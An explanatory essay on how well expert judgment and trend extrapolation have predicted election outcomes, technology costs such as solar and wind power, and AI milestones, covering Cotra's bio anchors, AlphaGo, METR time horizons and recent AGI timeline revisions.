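Over almost twenty years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions from 284 political scientists, economists, journalists and government officials. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a typical question had three possible answers, such as whether a government would lose ground, hold its position or gain at the next election. The expert divided ten points among the answers according to how likely each seemed.

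Tetlock scored the experts against a method that became known as the dart-throwing chimpanzee, which gave every answer a one-in-three chance, and against simple rules that predicted more of the same. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, report that the average expert did slightly better than the chimpanzee and slightly worse than the rules. Formal statistical models did best. The experts beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates by a wide margin.

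Tetlock did not find that experts are no better than chimpanzees, though people often cite the book as proof of this. Bryan Caplan, the economist with the perfect betting record, objected that the test made the chimpanzee's random guesses look better than they should, because the answers on offer were all fairly sensible. Nobody could lose points by predicting that an economy would grow by a million per cent, for example. Collins accepts this but thinks extrapolation is the right standard anyway, and by that standard the experts did badly. They had some excuse, since they answered anonymously, with nothing at stake, and probably often off the top of their heads, although predicting "no change" takes no effort either.

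Years of experience made no difference to accuracy, and experts were no better on their own subject than on other people's. Tetlock called experts who applied one big idea to everything "hedgehogs", and those who drew on many ideas and doubted all of them "foxes". The foxes were more accurate, and sometimes slightly beat the extrapolation rules. But the hedgehogs' average forecast was about as accurate as the foxes' average, and better than 95% of individual hedgehogs, because their extreme views often cancelled each other out.

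The intelligence agency IARPA's tournament, which produced the superforecasters, gave people more reason to try to beat extrapolation. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the Good Judgment Project's best method beat the simple average of untrained volunteers working alone by 60%. Recruiting better forecasters, training them and letting them work together each added about 10%. The largest gain, 35%, came from a better formula for combining the forecasts, which pushed the average closer to 0% or 100%. The paper compares human forecasts with each other, so it doesn't show whether the improved forecasts would have beaten extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute found no evidence that combined forecasts beat extrapolation in its 2022 tournament.

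Specialists have had some success over much longer periods. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists were better than educated outsiders at predicting which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, but no better at predicting which borders would change. The samples were small and the forecasters had little time to think. The result also depends on a few events that nearly happened. The specialists' lead would have been larger if Iran had acquired a bomb before 2022, and they would have had no lead if there had been a nuclear war.

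### Two laws of falling costs

Technology costs are closer to AI benchmarks than elections are, because someone can measure them every year. Forecasters mostly use one of two formulas. Moore's law, in its general form, has the cost of a technology falling by the same percentage each year:

p(t) = p₀ · e^(μt)

Here p₀ is the cost at the start, t is the time in years, and μ is negative if the cost is falling. Moravec's forecast of brain-equivalent hardware relied on this pattern. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying aircraft production, has the cost falling as a power of x, the total number of units ever made:

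p(x) = B · x^(−w)

B and w are constants, so every doubling of x cuts the cost by the same fraction, 1 − 2^(−w). If a boatyard's hundredth boat costs 20% less than its fiftieth, its two-hundredth should cost 20% less than its hundredth.

The formulas disagree about what a government can achieve by ordering more wind turbines. Under Wright's law, the extra orders make turbines cheaper sooner. Under Moore's law, only the date matters. But the two are hard to tell apart in practice, because production of a successful technology usually grows exponentially too. If x = x₀ · e^(gt), then Wright's law becomes

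p = B · x₀^(−w) · e^(−wgt)

which is Moore's law with μ = −wg. Solar power gives a rough example. Its output grew by 44% a year for three decades, according to Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, while costs fell by about 10% a year. That makes g about 0.36 and w about 0.27, so each doubling of production went with a fall in cost of about 17%.

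### Testing the laws on the past

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, backtested six such formulas on 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer. They repeated the test from every possible starting year. Wright's law did best and Moore's law was close behind. A more complicated formula combining the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they left it out of the final comparison.

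Errors grew steadily with the number of years ahead, τ, roughly as

√|log error| = a + b · τ

with b about 0.025 a year. From solar data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from household panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, and the expected error was a factor of five.

A later comparison, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found Wright's law only slightly more accurate. When one law was badly wrong, the other was usually wrong in the same direction, so agreement between them is weak evidence that a forecast is right.

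Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, improved the treatment of errors. If people fit a straight line through past costs and extend it, they assume that an unusually cheap year is a blip and that the cost will return to the line. Farmer and Lafond assumed instead that surprises last, so each year's cost starts from wherever the previous year's ended up. Their forecasts were more accurate on average, especially for the near future. On this model, the expected squared error, measured in units of the technology's usual yearly variation, is

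Ξ(τ) = (m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m)

where m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The τ inside the brackets comes from new surprises adding up, and τ²/m comes from having estimated the slope wrongly. For a forecast 20 years ahead, five years of data give 2 × (20 + 80) = 200, and 16 years of data give about 52. The typical error is the square root of these numbers, so the longer record cuts it by about half.

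They tested this with 6,391 forecasts, each based on only five yearly changes and made up to 20 years ahead. The squared errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large because good years tended to follow good years. With a correction for this, the formula matched the errors well. Beyond 11 years, progress was on average slightly slower than forecast.

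This is good evidence that cost trends persist, but the technologies were chosen with hindsight. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen over the whole record, dropping 13 that included crude oil, petrol and nuclear electricity. Someone forecasting in 1970 couldn't have made that selection, and Way and colleagues say the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation. The backtest therefore shows that technologies that improve tend to keep improving at a similar rate, but it doesn't test whether anyone can pick them out early. It is also not independent of the earlier backtest, since J. Doyne Farmer worked on both and much of the data is the same.

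### Solar power

In 1956 a solar panel cost $256 per watt, or about $1,910 in 2013 money. By 2013 the price had fallen to 82 cents. Costs rose for a few years in the 2000s because materials became expensive, but industry experts correctly expected the rise to be temporary.

But specialists greatly underestimated how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of the yearly rate of decline over that period, from nine teams whose computer models inform climate policy.

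| | Fall per year | Fall over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Average projection | 2.6% | 23% |
| Most optimistic projection | Under 6% | Under 46% |
| Long-run trend in panel prices | About 10% | About 65% |
| What happened | 15% | 80% |

Extending the trend would also have overestimated the cost, but by much less than any of the projections did. This is only partly a comparison between a formula and human opinion, because many of the models behind the projections contain Wright's law. The modellers added limits to it, such as a minimum cost for solar power, because without limits the models tended to show solar plants being built impossibly fast. But Way and colleagues know of no evidence for the minimum costs, and real costs repeatedly fell below them. The teams also call their results projections, not forecasts, though governments use them to plan.

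The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir gave Quartz another explanation. He said experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict that costs will fall 80% in ten years, as solar costs had just done. He also warned that material shortages could stop the decline, and prices did rise a little in early 2021.

Farmer and Lafond's own forecast extends the trend from the 2013 price to about 15 cents per watt in 2030, in 2013 money. Their 95% range runs from roughly one-eighth of that price to eight times it, and they give a 5% chance that solar panels will be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. That range is very wide for a technology with 33 years of data and one of the best-known trends in the world.

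### Experts against models in energy

The most direct comparison is *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021). It compares expert elicitations, which are structured surveys asking specialists for a range of future costs, with four methods based on Moore's or Wright's law. It checks both sets of forecasts, made with what was known at various past dates, against actual costs in 2019. The six technologies are nuclear power, solar panels, onshore wind, offshore wind, and two kinds of electrolyser, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen (CORDIS, *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*).

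The models' middle forecasts were closer than the experts' to the actual cost for five of the six. Both also gave ranges that should have contained the actual cost nine times out of ten, and the models' ranges contained it much more often than the experts' did. The experts were overconfident, and most of their ranges for 2030 are still narrower than the models'.

However, both methods overestimated costs for five of the six technologies. Policies to support clean energy probably sped up the decline. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* adds that the forecasts covered at most ten years and that the technologies were related, so one policy could affect several of them. Meng and colleagues don't claim that models are better in general. Six related technologies in one decade are a small sample, as are a handful of AI benchmarks after 2021.

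Two surveys about wind power suggest that experts revise their forecasts after such misses. By 2020, the cost of wind energy had fallen much further than specialists had predicted in 2015. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that when researchers asked again, the new cost forecasts for 2050 were about half the old ones. AI researchers made a similarly late correction after ChatGPT.

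Energy experts have sometimes been too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades experts forecast that American nuclear power would cost about a third of what it did. Costs had been rising, so extrapolating the simple trend would have predicted the high costs better.

### What reviews of old forecasts found

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) looked at published predictions about all kinds of technology, not just costs. It recorded nine attributes of each prediction, and only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, did better than opinion, and short-range forecasts did better than long-range ones. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology*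 (2026) describes a 2012 study for the US Defense Department with similar results, in which trend methods were better at predicting when something would happen. Carie Mullins worked on both studies, so they are not independent.

Fye and colleagues found that the forecasts they studied were as likely to be too late as too early, which is surprising given futurists' reputation for predicting things too early. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, but they couldn't explain why from their data.

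An older review found the same pattern. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that fewer than half arrived in time, but about 80% of those in computing and communication did. Steady trends are a plausible reason for the difference. The price of a transistor fell by about 40% a year for decades, so almost anything that needed only cheaper electronics was likely to become possible eventually. But a forecaster who was too optimistic about every field would also have scored best in the one that improved fastest.

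### Hydrogen and carbon capture

The clearest recent examples of too much optimism are the 2022 tournament's forecasts for renewable hydrogen and carbon capture. Extrapolation was not to blame for the carbon capture forecasts. Capturing carbon dioxide from the air was too new to have a useful trend, and an older technology, capturing it for use in oil fields, had not become any cheaper in 50 years. Extrapolating from that record would have suggested little progress.

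Hydrogen is a harder case, because a trend did point towards lower costs. In the study by Meng and colleagues, at least one of the two kinds of electrolyser was already cheaper in 2019 than every method had tended to predict. But a buyer of hydrogen also pays for the electricity, the rest of the plant and its construction, and those costs may not fall at the same rate. Even for the electrolysers, Way and colleagues found that the record was short and erratic, and that forecasts from it were less accurate than those for solar, wind or batteries. *The structure of technological learning*, a 2026 study, shows that forecasters who agree on how quickly costs fall with experience can still predict very different prices, depending on whether they think manufacturers in one region learn from plants built in another.

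### What carries over to AI

These backtests cover series like the price of computing, which has decades of data. METR's time horizons are also a measured quantity, but their record is only about seven years long. If AI behaves like other technologies, Farmer and Lafond's results give a rough idea of how large the errors from such a short record could be. They found that faster-improving technologies were also more erratic. For most of them, progress in a typical year differed from the trend by around three-quarters of a year's progress or somewhat more. With seven years of data, their formula gives a typical error of three to five years in the predicted date of something seven years away, depending on how much one allows for the short record and for runs of good years.

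Nobody has tested whether numbers from chemicals and memory chips apply to AI. But the calculation gives a reason to distrust the narrow interval around METR's doubling time, which comes from fitting a line and treating departures from it as temporary. If departures last, testing more models within the same seven years would not reduce the uncertainty much, because the estimated slope depends mainly on the first and last measurements and the time between them.

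Where there is no long data series to extrapolate, experts can still be useful if they answer a different question. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, a 2026 study, describes work in which specialists rated how complex a design was and how much it had to vary between customers, rather than forecasting costs. Researchers then looked up how fast costs had fallen for similar technologies. In tests on solar and wind power, the resulting ranges largely overlapped with what happened. An AI researcher could similarly judge which past benchmarks a new one resembles, then estimate the date from how quickly scores on those benchmarks rose.

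These comparisons don't give a date for AGI. Specialists had some success in forecasting which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, which, like AGI, is a milestone not measured by a price or a score. But several countries had already built nuclear weapons, so specialists knew what a weapons programme needed and what the early signs looked like. Forecasters have no earlier cases of AGI to learn from because nobody has built one.

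## When does extrapolating a trend fail?

Some extrapolations failed because one number in the calculation was wrong, others because the trend jumped, sped up or became too expensive to continue. In a few cases, forecasters extrapolated the trend correctly but misjudged what it would mean. Some of the resulting dates were too early and others too late.

### A wrong constant

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a forecast of transformative AI based on "biological anchors". Like Moravec, she compared computers with brains, but she estimated the computation needed to train such an AI rather than to run it. Because nobody knew the amount, she averaged several estimates from biology, giving more weight to the more plausible ones. One used the computation in a human brain, and another used the computation in the brains of all the animals that ever lived. She then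 projected when effective compute, the quantity Aschenbrenner later used, would reach the required amount. Her median date was around 2050.

Alexander reviewed Cotra's model in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using figures John Crox collected in 2025. Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew about 10.7-fold. Her forecasts of company spending and the price of computing were close, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. Her mistake was to assume that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, when their efficiency roughly tripled each year.

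Over ten years, growth of 30% a year multiplies efficiency by 14, while tripling every year multiplies it by 59,000. Assuming the first rate when the second is correct is alone enough to make a ten-year forecast of effective compute about 4,000 times too low.

Cotra took her figure mainly from a study of image recognition. By 2019, researchers needed 44 times less computation to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. She chose a slower rate because many researchers had been working directly on that benchmark, and she expected less progress on a goal nobody could yet measure. Later research found that the apparent pace varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already made most of the possible gains. But even the study's rate gives only a 180-fold improvement in ten years,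 so her adjustment explains a small part of the error.

The evidence available in 2020 is enough to explain Cotra's error about algorithmic progress, though that doesn't rule out social pressure. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspected that such pressure had decided her forecast, and that with a better figure for algorithms she would have adjusted something else to keep a respectable date. She did move her median to 2040 in 2022, mostly after further thought and conversation, and in the direction opinion was already moving. Alexander replied to the commenter that she had only one study of algorithmic progress to work from. She also cited an older one by Grace, but its halving times of 13 to 36 months would not have helped.

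Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later made the Olympiad bet with Christiano, rejected the method. He didn't trust the anchors, and he argued that if existing techniques would take until the 2050s, people would find better ones first, making the calculation irrelevant. He was right that the date was too late. The anchors mattered less than he thought, because if effective compute grows tenfold a year, a tenfold error in the computation required moves the date by only about a year. According to Alexander, removing every anchor except the most plausible one barely changes the result.

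*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on LessWrong, does not accept this as a defence. It argues that if an economist's forecast included both the Second Coming and the arrival of aliens, nobody would trust the rest of it just because the two cancelled out. It also points out that multiplying rough guesses works only when each is roughly right. Five guesses that are each off by a factor of two typically give an answer off by a factor of 4.6, because some of the errors cancel, but this doesn't help when one guess is off by a factor of thousands.

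Alexander and the reply also differ on whether Yudkowsky's new technique arrived. According to the reply, it did in 2024, when companies began giving models more computing time before they answered. Alexander considers that change too small to count.

AGI has not arrived, so nobody can tell yet whether Cotra's date is right. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which allowed for AI speeding up its own development, gave a date of 2043. Crox got 2030 from that model with the corrected growth rates.

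### A jump

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that Go programs had been improving by about one dan, or amateur grade, a year, and that if this continued, they might beat the world champion in about a decade. In May 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, one of the strongest programs, also told *Wired* it would take "maybe ten years".

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1. The trend extrapolation and the expert's forecast were both about eight years too late.

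Extra hardware explains only part of this, because the version of AlphaGo that ran on a single machine won 494 of 495 games against other programs. Those programs chose moves by playing out thousands of semi-random games from each position. AlphaGo had neural networks, trained on human games and on games against itself, that picked out promising moves and estimated who was ahead. The rating trend had measured how fast programmers were improving the older method, so it could not show when a better method would appear. The older method had itself caused a jump when Coulom and others introduced it in 2006.

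Coulom's forecast agreed with the trend, which may have made both look more reliable than they were, because an expert who has watched programs gain a grade a year may simply be extrapolating the same trend.

One expert did get the date right for Go. In 2007 Feng-hsiung Hsu, who helped build Deep Thought and Deep Blue, predicted in *IEEE Spectrum* that a machine could play the game at world-champion level within ten years. But he expected it to win by brute force, as Deep Blue had at chess, whereas AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue.

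### A change of slope

A change of slope is harder to notice than a jump because progress continues steadily, but at a new rate. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of dozens of benchmarks. At the end of 2025, Epoch found that the best models had been gaining about 15 points a year since around April 2024, compared with about 8 before. Todd notes the irony in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that people were then saying AI training had hit a wall.

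METR mentioned a possible speed-up when it announced its seven-month doubling time in March 2025. But *METR Time Horizons* points out that only six models supported the faster rate, so a forecaster had good reason to hesitate to use it. Todd chose numbers between the two trends. The table below shows how this affects a forecast made in March 2025 for the end of 2026, 21 months later.

| Assumption | Doublings in 21 months | Growth |
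|---|---|---|
| Old trend, doubling every 7 months | 3 | 8 times |
| Halfway between | 4.5 | 23 times |
| New trend, doubling every 3.5 months | 6 | 64 times |

The middle forecast is 2.8 times too low if the new trend holds and 2.8 times too high if the old one returns. This limits the largest possible error, but the forecast matches neither trend. A forecaster who can't choose between them would do better to give a range that includes both. Fitting a single line through all the data has much the same effect as averaging, and it is easier to do by accident, because most of the models in the data came out before the change.

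Forecasters can also mistake one unusual model for a new trend. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored far above earlier models. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated that the jump equaled 2.86 doublings of the time horizon in two months. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, it projected a 50% time horizon of 87 hours for Mythos. METR later measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version. If the usual ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons held, the 50% horizon was about 12 to 19 hours, and the projection was roughly five to seven times too high.

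Alexander counts two clear breaks in AI trends so far, one around 2010 in the size of training runs and one around 2024 in time horizons. Two breaks are far too few to estimate a reliable rate, but if they continued at that frequency, there would be nearly an even chance of another during a five-year forecast.

### Exponential or faster?

Forecasters who agree on the current doubling time can still disagree about whether it will shrink. Those who expect faster-than-exponential growth argue that an AI able to finish a one-year project needs few new skills to finish a two-year one, so later doublings should be easier. They also expect AI to speed up AI research.

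Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before. Then *n* doublings take

4 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

If each doubling is faster than the last, four doublings might take 14 months, compared with 16 on a plain exponential. That difference is too small to see in noisy data. Ten doublings would take 26 months instead of 40, and the time horizon on the accelerating curve would become infinite at 40 months. So measurements that barely distinguish the two curves today can support forecast dates more than a year apart.

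The AI Futures Project's dates show how much this uncertainty matters. The table gives median forecasts for different milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. It is harder to build than an Automated Coder.

| Forecast published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
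| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | – |
| November 2025 | AGI | About 2030 | – |
| Start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

During 2025 the dates moved later, as progress fell behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In 2026 they moved earlier again. By August, Lifland and colleagues wanted a trend that depended less on the shape of the curve, so they turned to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. If U is the uplift, they assume that U − 1 grows exponentially:

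waiting time = *d* × log₂((U\* − 1) / (U₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Those estimates put the Automated Coder 21 months away, in May 2028.

But the current uplift is hard to measure. METR measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 in an experiment, but considers this too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The average answer in a survey of Anthropic staff was 4. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 moves the date to spring 2029, and an uplift of 4 moves it to autumn 2027.

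METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025 on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate, that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up.

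The estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusion. But METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

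Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted METR's figures to mean that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. They all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. In August, Lifland's median forecast for the easier milestone had been January 2030.

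They tried several extrapolations, most of which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. They got the earliest date, February 2027, from their existing model by discarding every simulated future that did not match the 1.7 figure. This is questionable because the model had just failed. The few remaining futures are those in which its assumptions happened to produce rapid progress. If the actual progress had a cause that the model leaves out, those futures are a poor guide to what comes next. The team looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion.

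The update also depends on which of METR's estimates is right. If it is 1.4 and the share is still 80%, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.3, not 1.7. Mowshowitz thought the team had moved in the right direction, but he put the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warned that small differences in acceleration change the dates greatly.

A month earlier, Google DeepMind had reported the opposite for its own work. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating parts of the work, with people still involved. But at the end of November, Faridi's *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reported that the lab's chief now called AI's help in building its own successors a significant factor in recent gains.

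Progress may have sped up at one company and not the other, or Google's position may have changed within weeks. AI may also be speeding up well-defined tasks but not yet the whole process. Google assessed itself and Anthropic withheld key evidence, so we can't tell from the public record which explanation is right.

### Running out of inputs

A trend can also end because people can't keep paying for it. *AI and Compute*, published by OpenAI in 2018, found that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. At that rate, a record run in mid-2020 would have used about 600 times as much computation as AlphaGo Zero had in October 2017, but GPT-3, one of the largest models of 2020, used about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero.

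Training compute that doubles every 3.4 months grows 11.5-fold a year. If a dollar buys 40% more computation each year, budgets must grow about eightfold a year to sustain that trend. At that rate, a $1 million training run would be followed six years later by one costing $300 billion. The early growth was possible because researchers started with tiny budgets. Training compute kept growing after 2018, but much more slowly, so extrapolating the old trend would have overestimated it.

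Revenue growth faces a similar limit. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in April 2026 that Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and had passed $10 billion. Three more years at that rate would bring it to about $10 trillion, roughly a third of US GDP.

It is harder to predict when a limit will take effect. In 2022, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that companies would run out of high-quality text for training before 2026. By 2024 they had moved the date to between 2026 and 2032, because carefully filtered web pages had proved to be good training material and models could learn from the same text several times. In another 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 there would be enough electricity and chips for a training run 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's. On that estimate, physical limits leave room for several more years of growth, provided that someone funds it.

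Alexander guesses that a collapse in investment would delay AI by only a year or two, because Google or another rich company would buy its rivals' data centres cheaply and hire their researchers. A reader objected that nobody would then pay for new chip factories, so the supply of computing power would stop accelerating. According to Alexander's own review, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year because physical compute grew 3.6-fold and efficiency tripled. If companies stopped increasing physical compute but algorithms improved as before, a tenfold gain in effective compute would take about two years instead of one. The slowdown would probably be greater, since researchers also need computing power to test new algorithms.

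### Measuring the wrong thing

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that even an accurate forecast of benchmark scores would reveal little about AI's effect on the economy. GPT-4 reportedly did better than 90% of people on the American bar exam, but practising law is different from answering exam questions. Companies also have to build useful products, and customers then have to reorganise their work around those products. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and production lines. Naam's comparison of METR's time horizons with AI's work inside OpenAI and Google suggests a similar gap between tests and usefulness.

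AI's revenue suggests that it is useful outside of tests, since companies don't usually keep paying for software that only does well on them. For example, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, was earning over $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, nine months after its release. Forecasters in AI Digest's survey underestimated revenue more than any other quantity.

This is good evidence that the models are useful, but it doesn't show that they can replace the people who use them. A tool that saves a programmer an hour a day can earn billions while every programmer keeps their job. AI has had little effect on growth and employment so far, which is what you would expect if Narayanan and Kapoor are right.

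People who agree about the measurements can still make very different forecasts. Erdil, like Kokotajlo and his colleagues, expects rapid progress in 2027. But his median for the full automation of work is 2040, whereas they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since Erdil's milestone includes physical work. The rest comes from a disagreement about how much of a job remains once AI can do everything that researchers know how to test. Another year of rising benchmark scores would not settle that disagreement, because both sides expect scores to rise.

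### Warning signs

Cotra acknowledged the weak point of her model in her report, writing that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part. The blogger Nostalgebraist quoted this passage and warned that such a complicated model could depend on one or two numbers. Two years after the report, Marius Hobbhahn, founder of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, added that Cotra had used single values for rates that she should have treated as uncertain. This made the model overconfident, and it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect.

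In Go, the sign that the trend would break was a new method that did well on its first attempts. In December 2014, two teams published neural networks that could predict the moves of expert players. The better one, from researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, chose the expert's move 55% of the time. Without looking ahead, it was competitive with a program that simulated a million positions per move. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui ten months later. Someone who followed the research, and not only the ratings, had time to revise a ten-year forecast before that match.

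The warning sign for OpenAI's compute trend was the cost of extending it, which was easy to calculate on the day the trend was published. For the AI Futures Project, the warning sign was disagreement within the team. In August, Kokotajlo and Lifland had the same data and model, yet their medians were more than two years apart. Lifland's range from the 10th to the 90th percentile ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

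These signs are easier to find once the result is known, and similar warnings have often been false alarms, like those from chip engineers in the 1970s and the talk in 2024 of AI progress hitting a wall. A weak point also doesn't show whether a forecast will be too early or too late. Cotra's least researched number made her date too late, while extending OpenAI's unaffordable trend would have made a forecast too early. Until someone finds a better number, it makes sense to widen the forecast's range in both directions.
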